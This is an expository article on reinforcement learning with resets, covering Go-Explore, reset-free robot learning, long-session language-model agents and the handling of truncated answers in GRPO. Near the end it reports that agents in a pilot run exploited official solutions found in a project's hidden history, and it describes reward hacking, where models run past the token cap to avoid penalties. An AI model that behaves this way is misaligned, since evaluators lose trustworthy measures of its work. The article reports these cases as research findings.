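| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | 1,731,645 |

*Scores on Montezuma's Revenge, from First return, then explore.*

The versions with game knowledge used cells defined by the level, the room, the agent's position and the keys it held. A step cap of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, limited the highest score. Without the cap, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of game time.

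The version that scored 97,728 trained a policy to walk back to the chosen cell along the best known route instead of restoring a saved state. This takes extra steps but removes the need for a simulator that can save and load its state. The agent could also explore with this policy after it arrived, and it found more than four times as many new cells that way as with random actions. Training in a game with random disturbances also makes it clear early on whether a route depended on luck.

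Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on the correct shelf. It found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a bonus for visiting new cells also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience.

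### Why a broad set of starts helps

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explained why the usual starting states can leave a learner stuck. A learner that follows the policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. If the policy almost never reaches an important state, improving its behaviour there barely changes the measured return. In one of their examples, the states form a chain of 50 with the goal at one end, and two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent acting at random needs more than $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

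They proposed starting training episodes from a broader distribution $\mu$, while still aiming for good performance from the real starts. Suppose training stops when no change of policy would raise the average advantage, over the states that training visits, by more than $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy then falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

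Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of time the best policy spends in state $s$ when it begins from the real starts, with later steps counting for less. $\mu(s)$ is the share of training episodes that start in $s$. All values are scaled to averages per step. If the best policy spends 5% of its time in a state and 1% of training episodes start there, the ratio $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$ is 5. If only one episode in a million starts there, the ratio is 50,000.

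The bound is too loose to predict performance, since the first factor alone is $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99. But it shows that training needs more starts in states that the best policy often visits and where episodes rarely begin. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes, which a demonstration provides.

Training from a broad range of starts can also hurt performance. A policy that is optimal in every state is optimal from any start, but a network with limited capacity may only be able to improve in some states by getting worse in others. It can then do well on average over the training starts but badly from the real ones. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some real starts into the training distribution.

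### What a return to earlier states makes possible

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) study an agent that can return to any state it has already seen, as Go-Explore does. They prove that this ability lets the agent learn efficiently in a class of problems that earlier methods could handle only in special cases. An example would be a robot that navigates by camera beside a busy road. Only a few facts matter, such as which room it is in, but the images also show traffic that the robot's actions don't affect.

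Their algorithm, SimGolf, finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of samples that, apart from logarithmic factors, grows no faster than

$$\frac{H^5 S^3 A^3 \log|\Phi|}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of situations that matter, $A$ the number of actions, and $|\Phi|$ the number of candidate rules for recognising the situation from an image. The number of possible images doesn't appear, so the traffic can vary without limit.

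SimGolf uses resets to separate errors in value estimates from luck. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability, so its correct value is 5. After a single try, an estimate of 5 looks wrong by 5 whichever state follows. If the agent can restore the state and repeat the action many times, the results average close to 5, which shows that the estimate was right.

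The agent needs resets only during training. SimGolf requires too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, but its guarantees require stronger assumptions. They conjecture that an agent can't learn efficiently from ordinary episodes alone under SimGolf's assumptions. In 2024, they noted that agents trained on ordinary episodes were still far behind Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge.

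### Comparing several futures from one saved state

Resets can also show how much a particular decision mattered. Complete episodes usually differ in many decisions, so it is hard to tell which one changed the outcome. If the agent instead continues twice from the same saved state, both runs share the same past, and any difference in outcome comes from what happened afterwards.

This is useful for language-model agents, which often receive a single reward for success at the end of a long task. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task, compares their final rewards and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each attempt in two. The agent first makes eight short opening sequences of actions from the same starting point. The method groups these openings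 by where they lead, and the agent then tries twice to finish the task from each distinct endpoint.

Suppose four openings lead to endpoint A and four to endpoint B, and the agent makes two attempts from each endpoint. Both attempts from A succeed, but only one from B does. The estimated success rate is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which averages 0.75 over the eight openings. The openings that led to A get credit of +0.25, and those that led to B get −0.25. For the second half, the method compares only attempts from the same endpoint. The successful attempt from B gets +1 and the failed one gets −1, while both attempts from A get 0 because they did equally well.

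Training first works backwards along a recorded solution, much like Salimans and Chen's method. Once the agent reliably succeeds from the real start, it moves to a forward stage, where it makes its own openings from there. These openings gradually get longer, so the agent also practises from states that aren't in the recording.

Du and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained two small open models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Their strongest baseline overall, GiGPO, compares actions taken in states that happen to recur across attempts.

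| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| Reverse, then forward | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

*Success rates from Du and colleagues, who took the GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier work.*

On WebShop with the smaller model, the reverse stage alone, with ordinary credit, reached 68.8%. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%. Splitting the credit in the reverse stage raised it to 76.6%, and splitting it in both stages raised it to 80.2%. The final result varied by 3.9 points between evaluation runs of the same trained model, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

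An agent trained only along a recording would get little practice with the states it reaches after leaving that path, and the forward stage addresses this weakness. Late in the reverse stage, eight openings led to only 2.2 different endpoints on average, and in 46% of groups all eight led to the same one. Early in the forward stage, the average rose to 6.7. The method needs a successful recording for each training task and an environment that can reliably return to an intermediate state. If every attempt from every endpoint fails, the agent learns nothing.

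### Replaying one morning of a simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses saved states in a task where mistakes can take weeks to show up. The agent buys produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. If it delivers too little, customers gradually reduce their later orders. It can protect those orders by having the simulator buy any missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the normal wholesale price.

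The simulator can restore any morning and replay it with different decisions. The researchers used this to examine 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should restock an item after a shortage. The models had followed their notes in only eight cases. When the researchers replayed the episodes and placed the orders described in the notes, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Everything before the change was identical, so the gain came from placing those orders.

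For training, they restored mornings between day 60 and day 85 from earlier runs by leading models. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, then played four continuations to the end of the quarter. All four faced the same future random events as the original run. A continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 if it made less or crashed. The credit for continuation $i$ was

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

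where $R_i$ is its score and $\bar R$ is the average of the four. If one continuation wins, it gets +3 and the others −1. If all four win or all four lose, there is nothing to compare and the credit is zero.

| Continuation | Bought on days 60–62 | Missing deliveries | Emergency purchases | Quarterly profit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | +1 |
| 2 | 956 kg | 29.5 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | +1 |
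| 3, withdrew customer protection | 667 kg | 109.7 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | −1 |
| 4, ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60.0 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | −1 |

*Four continuations from the same morning, from Bansal and colleagues. The original run made −$3,632.*

Using profit in dollars as the reward worked less well than a simple win-or-lose score. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash made the other three continuations look excellent even when they did much worse than the original run. Over the same starting states, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the win-or-lose score.

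Copying the leading models' actions had failed earlier in the project. After training on 65,235 actions from profitable runs, a different model crashed or broke the rules of the interface in 17 of 24 continuations and never beat the original run. The models and instructions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison with learning from restored states.

Bansal and colleagues then took the model trained on restored states and tested it for 12 simulated quarters on a business it had not been trained on. It withdrew customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter, down from three. Its average result improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. It still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter.

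Much of the remaining loss came from emergency purchases, which cost $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues link these purchases to poor stocking decisions early in the quarter. None of the training episodes started before day 60, so the model never practised those early decisions. As a next step, the researchers propose starting some continuations between day 12 and day 59.

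## Can an agent learn when nothing resets the world?

Resetting a simulator takes one line of code, but on a real robot someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, describe a robot hand that learned to rotate balls. To reset it, the researchers placed a funnel under the hand to catch dropped balls and programmed a second arm to pick them up. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, write that scripted resets like this one usually suit only one task and are so brittle that a person still has to watch.

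In reset-free learning, the environment is rarely or never reset to a start state. Each attempt begins wherever the last one ended, and a robot can't restore a saved state as Go-Explore does.

### Two ways to score an agent that never starts over

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this setting. Training starts once, from a state drawn from the start-state distribution, and continues without resets. At each step $t$, the algorithm chooses an action and outputs $\pi_t$, its current best policy for the task. The action doesn't have to come from that policy, so the agent can explore.

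The first measure suits a robot that will later do the task from its normal start states. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return from those states and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the algorithm should minimise the total shortfall

$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\bigr]$$

This favours algorithms that learn quickly. The researchers also report the return of the final policy. The second measure suits a robot that has to be useful while it learns, such as one that keeps a house clean. It is the average reward per step over the robot's lifetime:

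$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right]$$

Suppose the corridor has no pit, and the robot earns 1 for every step it spends in cell 6, the goal. If it reaches the goal once and stays there, its average reward during training is almost perfect. But it has walked there from cell 3 only once, so its policy may fail when a test starts in cell 3. With a reset every 20 steps, a million steps of training would have included 50,000 such walks.

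The framework also allows a reset with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, so the agent gets one every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Ordinary benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a person intervened every few hours or days, the agent would take 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

### Stuck at the goal or lost far away

Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, SAC, on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, varying the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both did much worse as resets became rarer. The cheetah runs on an endless plain, so in theory it shouldn't need resets. The researchers attribute its poor performance to the long chain of bootstrapped estimates, each of which depends on the next. When they counted future reward as zero on every thousandth step, the cheetah learned well again. Pardo and colleagues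 had shown that this calculation is wrong for a task without an end, but here the bias made learning more stable. The change didn't help the fish, which has to reach a target and can't practise again until it has moved away.

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) found the corridor problem when they trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target position. Without resets, the object spent much of training near the target, but the policy did very badly in tests that started with the object elsewhere.

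Agents can also get stuck in bad states or wander too far. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, a forerunner of TD3, without resets on five simulated robots. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run. On three tasks, all four algorithms failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs. They then added random resets, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. For a swimming robot, the best of these settings improved the final reward by 370% with DDPG, 465% with TD3 and 1,384% with SAC.

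In one run without resets, a humanoid that was supposed to stand up stayed in a small region close to the floor. The angle of the swimmer's front segment instead drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, in the first million steps. Each extra turn gave the network a new input, even though the robot's posture was the same. When the researchers recorded angles so that a full turn returned to the same number, the three algorithms improved by 347% to 1,608% without any resets. Resets had therefore helped the swimmer largely by keeping the inputs within a familiar range.

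Wan and colleagues also studied tasks where a robot that falls loses 10 points and returns to the start, but rewards after the reset still count. Agents trained on these tasks did better at them than agents trained on ordinary episodes, because they accepted more falls in exchange for higher rewards. A larger penalty for resets reduced the number of resets and sometimes even raised the total reward. Letting the agents decide when to reset worked less well, and some did worse than an agent acting at random.

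Adding a constant to every reward also caused problems. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a constant of 1 adds 1,000, and the network still has to learn the small differences between the values of actions. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward made the algorithms insensitive to the constant.

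### Learning to undo the task

One remedy is to have the robot practise the way back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the start. They take turns as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action. The reset policy's value network estimates how well the robot could return to the start after taking it.
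2. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once. This is an early abort.
3. If no abort occurs, the forward policy continues until its step cap, and then the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails to reach a start state in $N$ consecutive attempts, the program asks for a manual reset.

Suppose the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise. Its value estimate is then roughly the probability that it gets back. With a threshold of 0.4, a robot on a clifftop is allowed to take a step with an estimate of 0.9 but not one with an estimate of 0.3. As the reset policy improves, more actions exceed the threshold and the robot can explore further.

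Value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the researchers trained 20 value networks and usually stopped the forward policy if any network's estimate fell below the threshold. With a single network, the agent failed to learn to push a puck to a target with an arm.

All the experiments were in simulation. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. On the puck task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched it with half as many manual resets. A cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because it spent less time at the bottom waiting for a reset.

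The reset policy can also be the one that learns the useful skill. Eysenbach and colleagues started with a peg in a hole, then had the forward policy remove it and the reset policy put it back. At first, early aborts stopped the removal while the peg was still close to the hole. The aborts came later as insertion improved, so the reset policy practised from further and further away, much as in a reverse curriculum. An agent that practised only insertion, with a person removing the peg after every episode, never learned the task.

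An agent can't learn to recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether a block is out of reach or a glass is broken. This matters most when the harm is permanent.

### Disturbing the scene instead of restoring it

A robot that always returns to the same start gets little practice anywhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the reset policy with a perturbation policy, which earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The task policy and the perturbation policy alternate, each acting for the same fixed number of steps. The robot computes its own task reward from camera images, using a network trained on example images of the finished task.

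The full system, R3L, was the only method to solve all three simulated tasks, each tested with ten seeds. R3L includes a network that compresses each camera image into a few numbers. A policy trained to return to a chosen state did well on the easier tasks, but its results on the hardest task depended heavily on which state the researchers chose.

A real three-fingered hand then trained unattended. After 17 hours it could turn a valve to within 15 degrees of the target, and after 5 hours it could slide beads to within 2 centimetres, from nearly all the starting positions tested. Without perturbations, it failed from most of those positions. Neither the valve nor the beads can roll out of reach, so these tasks avoid the worst problem of training without resets.

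### Choosing an easier place to start

Wherever the robot practises from, it has to get there itself. VaPRL, the method in Sharma and colleagues' paper on subgoal curricula, chooses places from which the robot already has a reasonable chance of success. For a task goal $g$, it picks the start

$$C(g) = \arg\min_s\; d(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s,g)\ge v_{\min}$$

where $d(s)$ is the distance of state $s$ from the real start, $V(s,g)$ is the estimated value of trying to reach the goal from $s$, and $v_{\min}$ is a fixed threshold. Early in training, only states near the goal pass the threshold. Later, the chosen start moves back towards the real one. If no state qualifies, the method takes the one with the highest value. The robot goes to the chosen state, attempts the task from there and repeats the cycle.

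VaPRL was tested on moving a mug, closing a door and lifting an object with a simulated hand, with a few demonstrations of each task and of returning to the start. The set-up allowed a reset every 200,000 or 400,000 steps, instead of every 200 or 400 as in ordinary training. This meant 500 times fewer resets for the door and 1,000 times fewer for the other two tasks, with under 20 resets in total. The agent could still learn, matching ordinary training on the door and beating it on the mug, even though it spent about half its time returning to the start.

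To check that VaPRL's choice of starting states was responsible for its results, the researchers had the simulator place the agent directly at each method's chosen start in the mug task. The agent did better with VaPRL's starts than with the fixed start or with starts spread evenly over all states. VaPRL assumes that the robot can undo anything it does.

### The methods on one benchmark

Sharma and colleagues compared the methods on EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They scored three of the tasks from 0 to 1:

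| Training | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy only | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Task and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation (R3L) | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Chosen starts (VaPRL) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training with frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Average return of the final policy over five seeds, from Sharma and colleagues.*

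"Task and reset policies" here means simply alternating between the two. The methods worked on the first two tasks, but none could insert the peg. VaPRL relies on demonstrations, so it wasn't tested on the other three tasks, which involved a kitchen, a light bulb and a walking robot and had no demonstrations. The remaining methods all did worse than ordinary training on those three tasks. During training without resets, the peg got stuck around the goal box and the walking robot strayed far from its targets.

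The ranking was different on the second measure, average reward during training. The agent with only a task policy came first on two of the six tasks, including the mug task, where its final policy was the worst. It could go to the goal and keep collecting reward there, while the other methods made their agents leave.

On the mug task, training without resets did make agents less dependent on the usual starting positions. When tests began from random positions instead, the performance of the ordinary agent, which trained with resets, fell by 37.4%. The drop was 14.3% with a reset policy and 2% with VaPRL.

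### Practising in a learned model

Later work reduced the amount of real experience needed. Yang and colleagues used a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. The agent can practise on imagined experience, where it can restart at any time. They began with PEG, an existing agent that seeks out places where its model's predictions are uncertain. Without resets, PEG explored too widely, spending a lot of time on states irrelevant to the task.

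MoReFree regularly brings the agent back to a start state. With a probability of 20%, it sends the agent to a task goal and then to a start state, and lets it explore after each. Otherwise it sends the agent somewhere unfamiliar. In imagined practice, 10% of the agent's targets are task goals, 10% are start states and 80% are states it has visited before.

On seven of eight simulated tasks, MoReFree and a version of PEG adapted to training without resets outperformed earlier reset-free methods, without demonstrations or rewards from the environment. MoReFree beat the adapted PEG by 45%, 13% and 36% on the three hardest tasks, where it collected 1.3 to 5 times as much data from relevant states. It learned to pick blocks out of corners and put them back in the middle of the table. MoReFree still needed some free exploration, and did worse when it always aimed for task goals and start states.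 Both methods struggled to close a door, which the researchers think is because closing it is harder to predict than to do.

### Robots that already know something

Many current robots start from a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model can keep learning without frequent resets. They trained two such models with PPO on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each task lasted up to 80 steps, and the next began with the objects where the previous one had left them.

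With a reset after every task, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached a success rate of 65%. With a reset every 320 steps, OpenVLA reached 37% and SpatialVLA 25%. With a reset every 2,560 steps, they reached 0% and 2%, respectively. Part of the drop came from the arm's position at the start of each task, because demonstrations usually start from one fixed pose. Moving the arm back to that pose between tasks needs no human help, and it raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points at the shorter interval and 10 points at the longer one.

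The objects were harder to deal with because they gradually spread out until some fell off the table or ended up out of reach, after which the robot could earn no reward until the next reset. The researchers tried several remedies on SpatialVLA, keeping the interval of 2,560 steps and the automatic arm movement. Resetting more often at the start of training raised the success rate from 14% to 40%, and resetting whenever an object was out of reach raised it to 64%. The latter also worked best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets.

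Two older ideas failed. Training the robot to put objects back did no better than occasional scheduled resets, and a version of the perturbation method learned none of the tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that these extra skills are as hard to learn as the original tasks, and that the robot can lose an object while practising them. However, models trained with a reset every 320 steps performed better with unfamiliar object positions and task sequences than those trained with a reset after every task. This agrees with the earlier results on the mug task.

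On real robots, other projects in 2026 had large pretrained models organise the resets:

- In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset programs. To practise inserting a graphics card, for example, the robot finds the motherboard, pulls the card out and carries it back to a waiting position. The programs check for failures and try again.
- *RADAR* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations, uses a vision-language model to plan each task together with its reverse. If the task succeeds but the reversal fails, the system keeps the recording of the task and discards the failed reversal.
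- *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) has vision-language models run the whole training loop. It also describes an earlier system in which a second robot resets a humanoid, keeps it safe and sets its training schedule.

*ALOE* (2026), a method for improving vision-language-action models, still relies on people to supervise the robot's real-world practice, and the paper names automated resets as the next step.

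### Language-model agents that keep their history

A language-model agent usually gets an implicit reset, because each test or training task begins with an empty conversation. In everyday use, however, a coding assistant may work through many tasks in one session and keep its files and notes. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *No Reset* by giving agents the same tasks separately and in one long session, with the same grading.

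The experiments used two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated phone. Each session contained up to 20 tasks, and messages, calendar entries and mistakes carried over from one task to the next. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real software problems, and each session contained up to 40 from the same project. The agent kept its conversation and personal files between tasks, but the project's code was reset to the correct starting version before each one.

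Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both conditions on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three wrote less and explored less in long sessions, which saved effort but let old mistakes spread. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded in 77.2% of runs, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between tasks or models.

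On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers increased the amount of text the models could take in from 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments). All three models then did worse in long sessions.

In a faulty pilot run, agents discovered the official solutions in the project's hidden history. They carried this knowledge into later tasks, and by the third task they were solving every one. Agents working on separate tasks never used the trick, because each reset erased what they had found.

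The researchers then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 9,600 tasks in the style of GAIA2. Training on separate tasks raised its average reward by only 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555, because the model could already do much of what the tasks required. When the same tasks followed a long history, the average reward started at 0.232 and rose by 91%, to 0.443.

Training on separate tasks also gave the model no practice handling its own earlier work. On SWE-Bench Pro, it spent about 3.5 turns per task on testing when the tasks were separate but only 1.2 in a long session. As sessions went on, it more often submitted no code change.

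Sequential training, which the researchers call Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including the model's failures. The model makes eight separate attempts to continue it through the next six tasks. The reward for task $i$ is

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\cdot\frac{1}{6-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{6} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the score on the task itself, mostly for success and partly for taking the right actions. The last task has no later ones, so its reward is just its own score. Suppose the model scores 1 on the first task. If its later scores average 0.4, the first task earns 0.91, and if they average 0.8, it earns 0.97. The model therefore has a small incentive to leave useful files and accurate notes behind. Training compares each reward with the average over all tasks and attempts that continue the same saved session.

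The researchers tested the results on SWE-Bench Pro, although the training had included no software engineering:

| Training | Separate tasks | One session | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| One task after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Six tasks without the history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

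*Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro, from Froger and colleagues.*

Seq-RL reduced the gap to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for training on separate tasks. Most of that improvement came from practice with a long history, since training on just one task after a long history reduced the gap to 6.3. Training on six tasks in a row mainly made the model more efficient, cutting its output by 21% to 41% across the three test sets.

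The evidence for rewarding later outcomes is even weaker. In long sessions, the model solved 42.0% of the software tasks with that part of the reward and 39.1% without it, and the margins of error overlap. Froger and colleagues call this evidence limited, and they tested the training on only one model.

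## What happens when a language model's answer hits the token cap?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each answer is an episode. The question is the start state. At every step the model adds one token, and the new state is the question plus everything written so far. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this environment has no randomness of its own, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. An answer normally ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token, so the length of the episode depends on the model.

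An episode terminates when the model produces the end-of-text token. The answer is then complete, and a program can check it. If the answer reaches the token cap first, the maximum length allowed during training, the episode is truncated. Developers set a cap because long answers take time and memory, but a model cut off at token 8,192 might have reached the right result at token 9,000.

Training usually gives a single reward at the end, for a correct final answer. Developers nearly always set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward however long it is. The survey suggests a slightly lower factor as a mild way to discourage length, but few people have tried it.

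### Why the learner can't bootstrap at the cap

For a robot, partial-episode bootstrapping would fill the gap with the estimated value of the last state. Most language-model training has no such estimate. GRPO instead compares a group of answers to the same question. If answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, each of its tokens gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. This saves the cost of a separate value network. The group average does estimate the value of the question before the model has written anything, but it can't show whether a half-finished solution is close to the answer or going round in circles.

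PPO does include a value network and could bootstrap at the cap, but the survey finds that nearly all methods for language models rely on complete returns. Developers therefore need a rule for cut-off answers, and they commonly use one of these:

- Score the answer as wrong.
- Leave it out of the training loss, which is called overlong filtering.
- Apply a graded length penalty, which begins some way before the cap and grows with every further token.

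### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question. Three are right, two are wrong and three reach the cap. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484 = +1.29$, and the other five each get −0.77.

Overlong filtering has two versions, which differ in whether the cut-off answers count in the group average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the filter as a mask on the loss. The mask is 1 if an answer contains the end-of-text token and 0 if it doesn't. Masking only the loss leaves the average at 0.375. If the developer also removes the cut-off answers from the average, the five remaining answers have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.490.

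For the graded penalty, take the version in *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its cap is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty for an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The system adds this to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose one of the right answers has 18,432 tokens and the other finished answers have fewer than 16,384. The long right answer then earns 0.5, and each cut-off answer earns −2. (Using −1 instead of 0 for failures wouldn't change the other rules' advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.)

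| Rule for cut-off answers | Right, short (2) | Right, long (1) | Wrong (2) | Cut off (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop from the loss only | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Drop from the loss and the average | +0.82 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Graded length penalty | +1.35 | +0.95 | −0.25 | −1.05 |

*Advantage of each answer in a group of eight.*

Scoring cut-off answers as wrong penalizes sound reasoning for being long. A solution that needed another 500 tokens gets the same score of −0.77 as one with an arithmetic error, and training makes the model less likely to write any of the unfinished solution's steps, including the correct ones.

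Dropping cut-off answers from both the loss and the average avoids this but removes the incentive to finish. The finished answers' advantages then sum to zero, so finishing brings no net gain. An answer that would be wrong gets a higher advantage by running past the cap, 0 instead of −1.22. If the cut-off answers still count in the average, the finished answers' advantages sum to about +2.3, which leaves some incentive to finish.

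Dropping a cut-off answer from both the loss and the group average has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the average of the finished answers, because an answer with that reward has an advantage of zero. It therefore amounts to guessing that the cut-off answer would have been right as often as the finished ones, which is probably too generous. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model's incorrect answers to competition problems averaged 736 reasoning steps, while its correct answers averaged 245.

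With the graded penalty, a wrong answer that finishes loses much less than one that reaches the cap. Training therefore favors stopping to guess when the model runs short of tokens. The long right answer still gets a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the short right answers.

### Finishing more often, reasoning less well

He, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, and scored answers that reached the cap as wrong. At first, around 40% of answers reached it. The share of correct answers rose throughout training, but among the answers that finished, accuracy fell sharply for the first 100 steps and then recovered only slightly.

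The two trends fit together because a cut-off answer can't earn anything. For a given question, the expected reward is

$$J = p_{\text{finish}} \times a_{\text{finish}}$$

where $p_{\text{finish}}$ is the probability that an answer finishes and $a_{\text{finish}}$ is the accuracy of the answers that do. Suppose 60% of answers finish and half of those are right, for an expected reward of 0.30. If the model learns to finish 85% of the time but is right in only 40% of those cases, the reward rises to 0.34. Writing shorter answers is the easier way to gain reward early on, so the model does that first.

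He and colleagues then compared scoring cut-off answers as wrong with both versions of filtering, using 16 answers per question and the same 8K cap. When they dropped cut-off answers from both the loss and the average, the accuracy of finished answers kept rising, as intended. But the share of answers that reached the cap also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, and it is the result we would expect from the −1.22 and the 0 in the eight-answer example. When they dropped cut-off answers from the loss but kept them in the average, the results lay between the other two.

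The differences disappeared when the models had enough tokens to finish their answers. With 32K tokens, all the versions reached the same accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The model trained without filtering used far fewer tokens, so He and colleagues left filtering out of their final method.

### Where filtering helps

Other groups did see an improvement. In *DAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO and 36% once overlong filtering was added. A change to the limit on each update added two points, and the graded length penalty added another three. The researchers added these changes one after another, so the three-point gain is the penalty's effect on a system that already had the other two changes.

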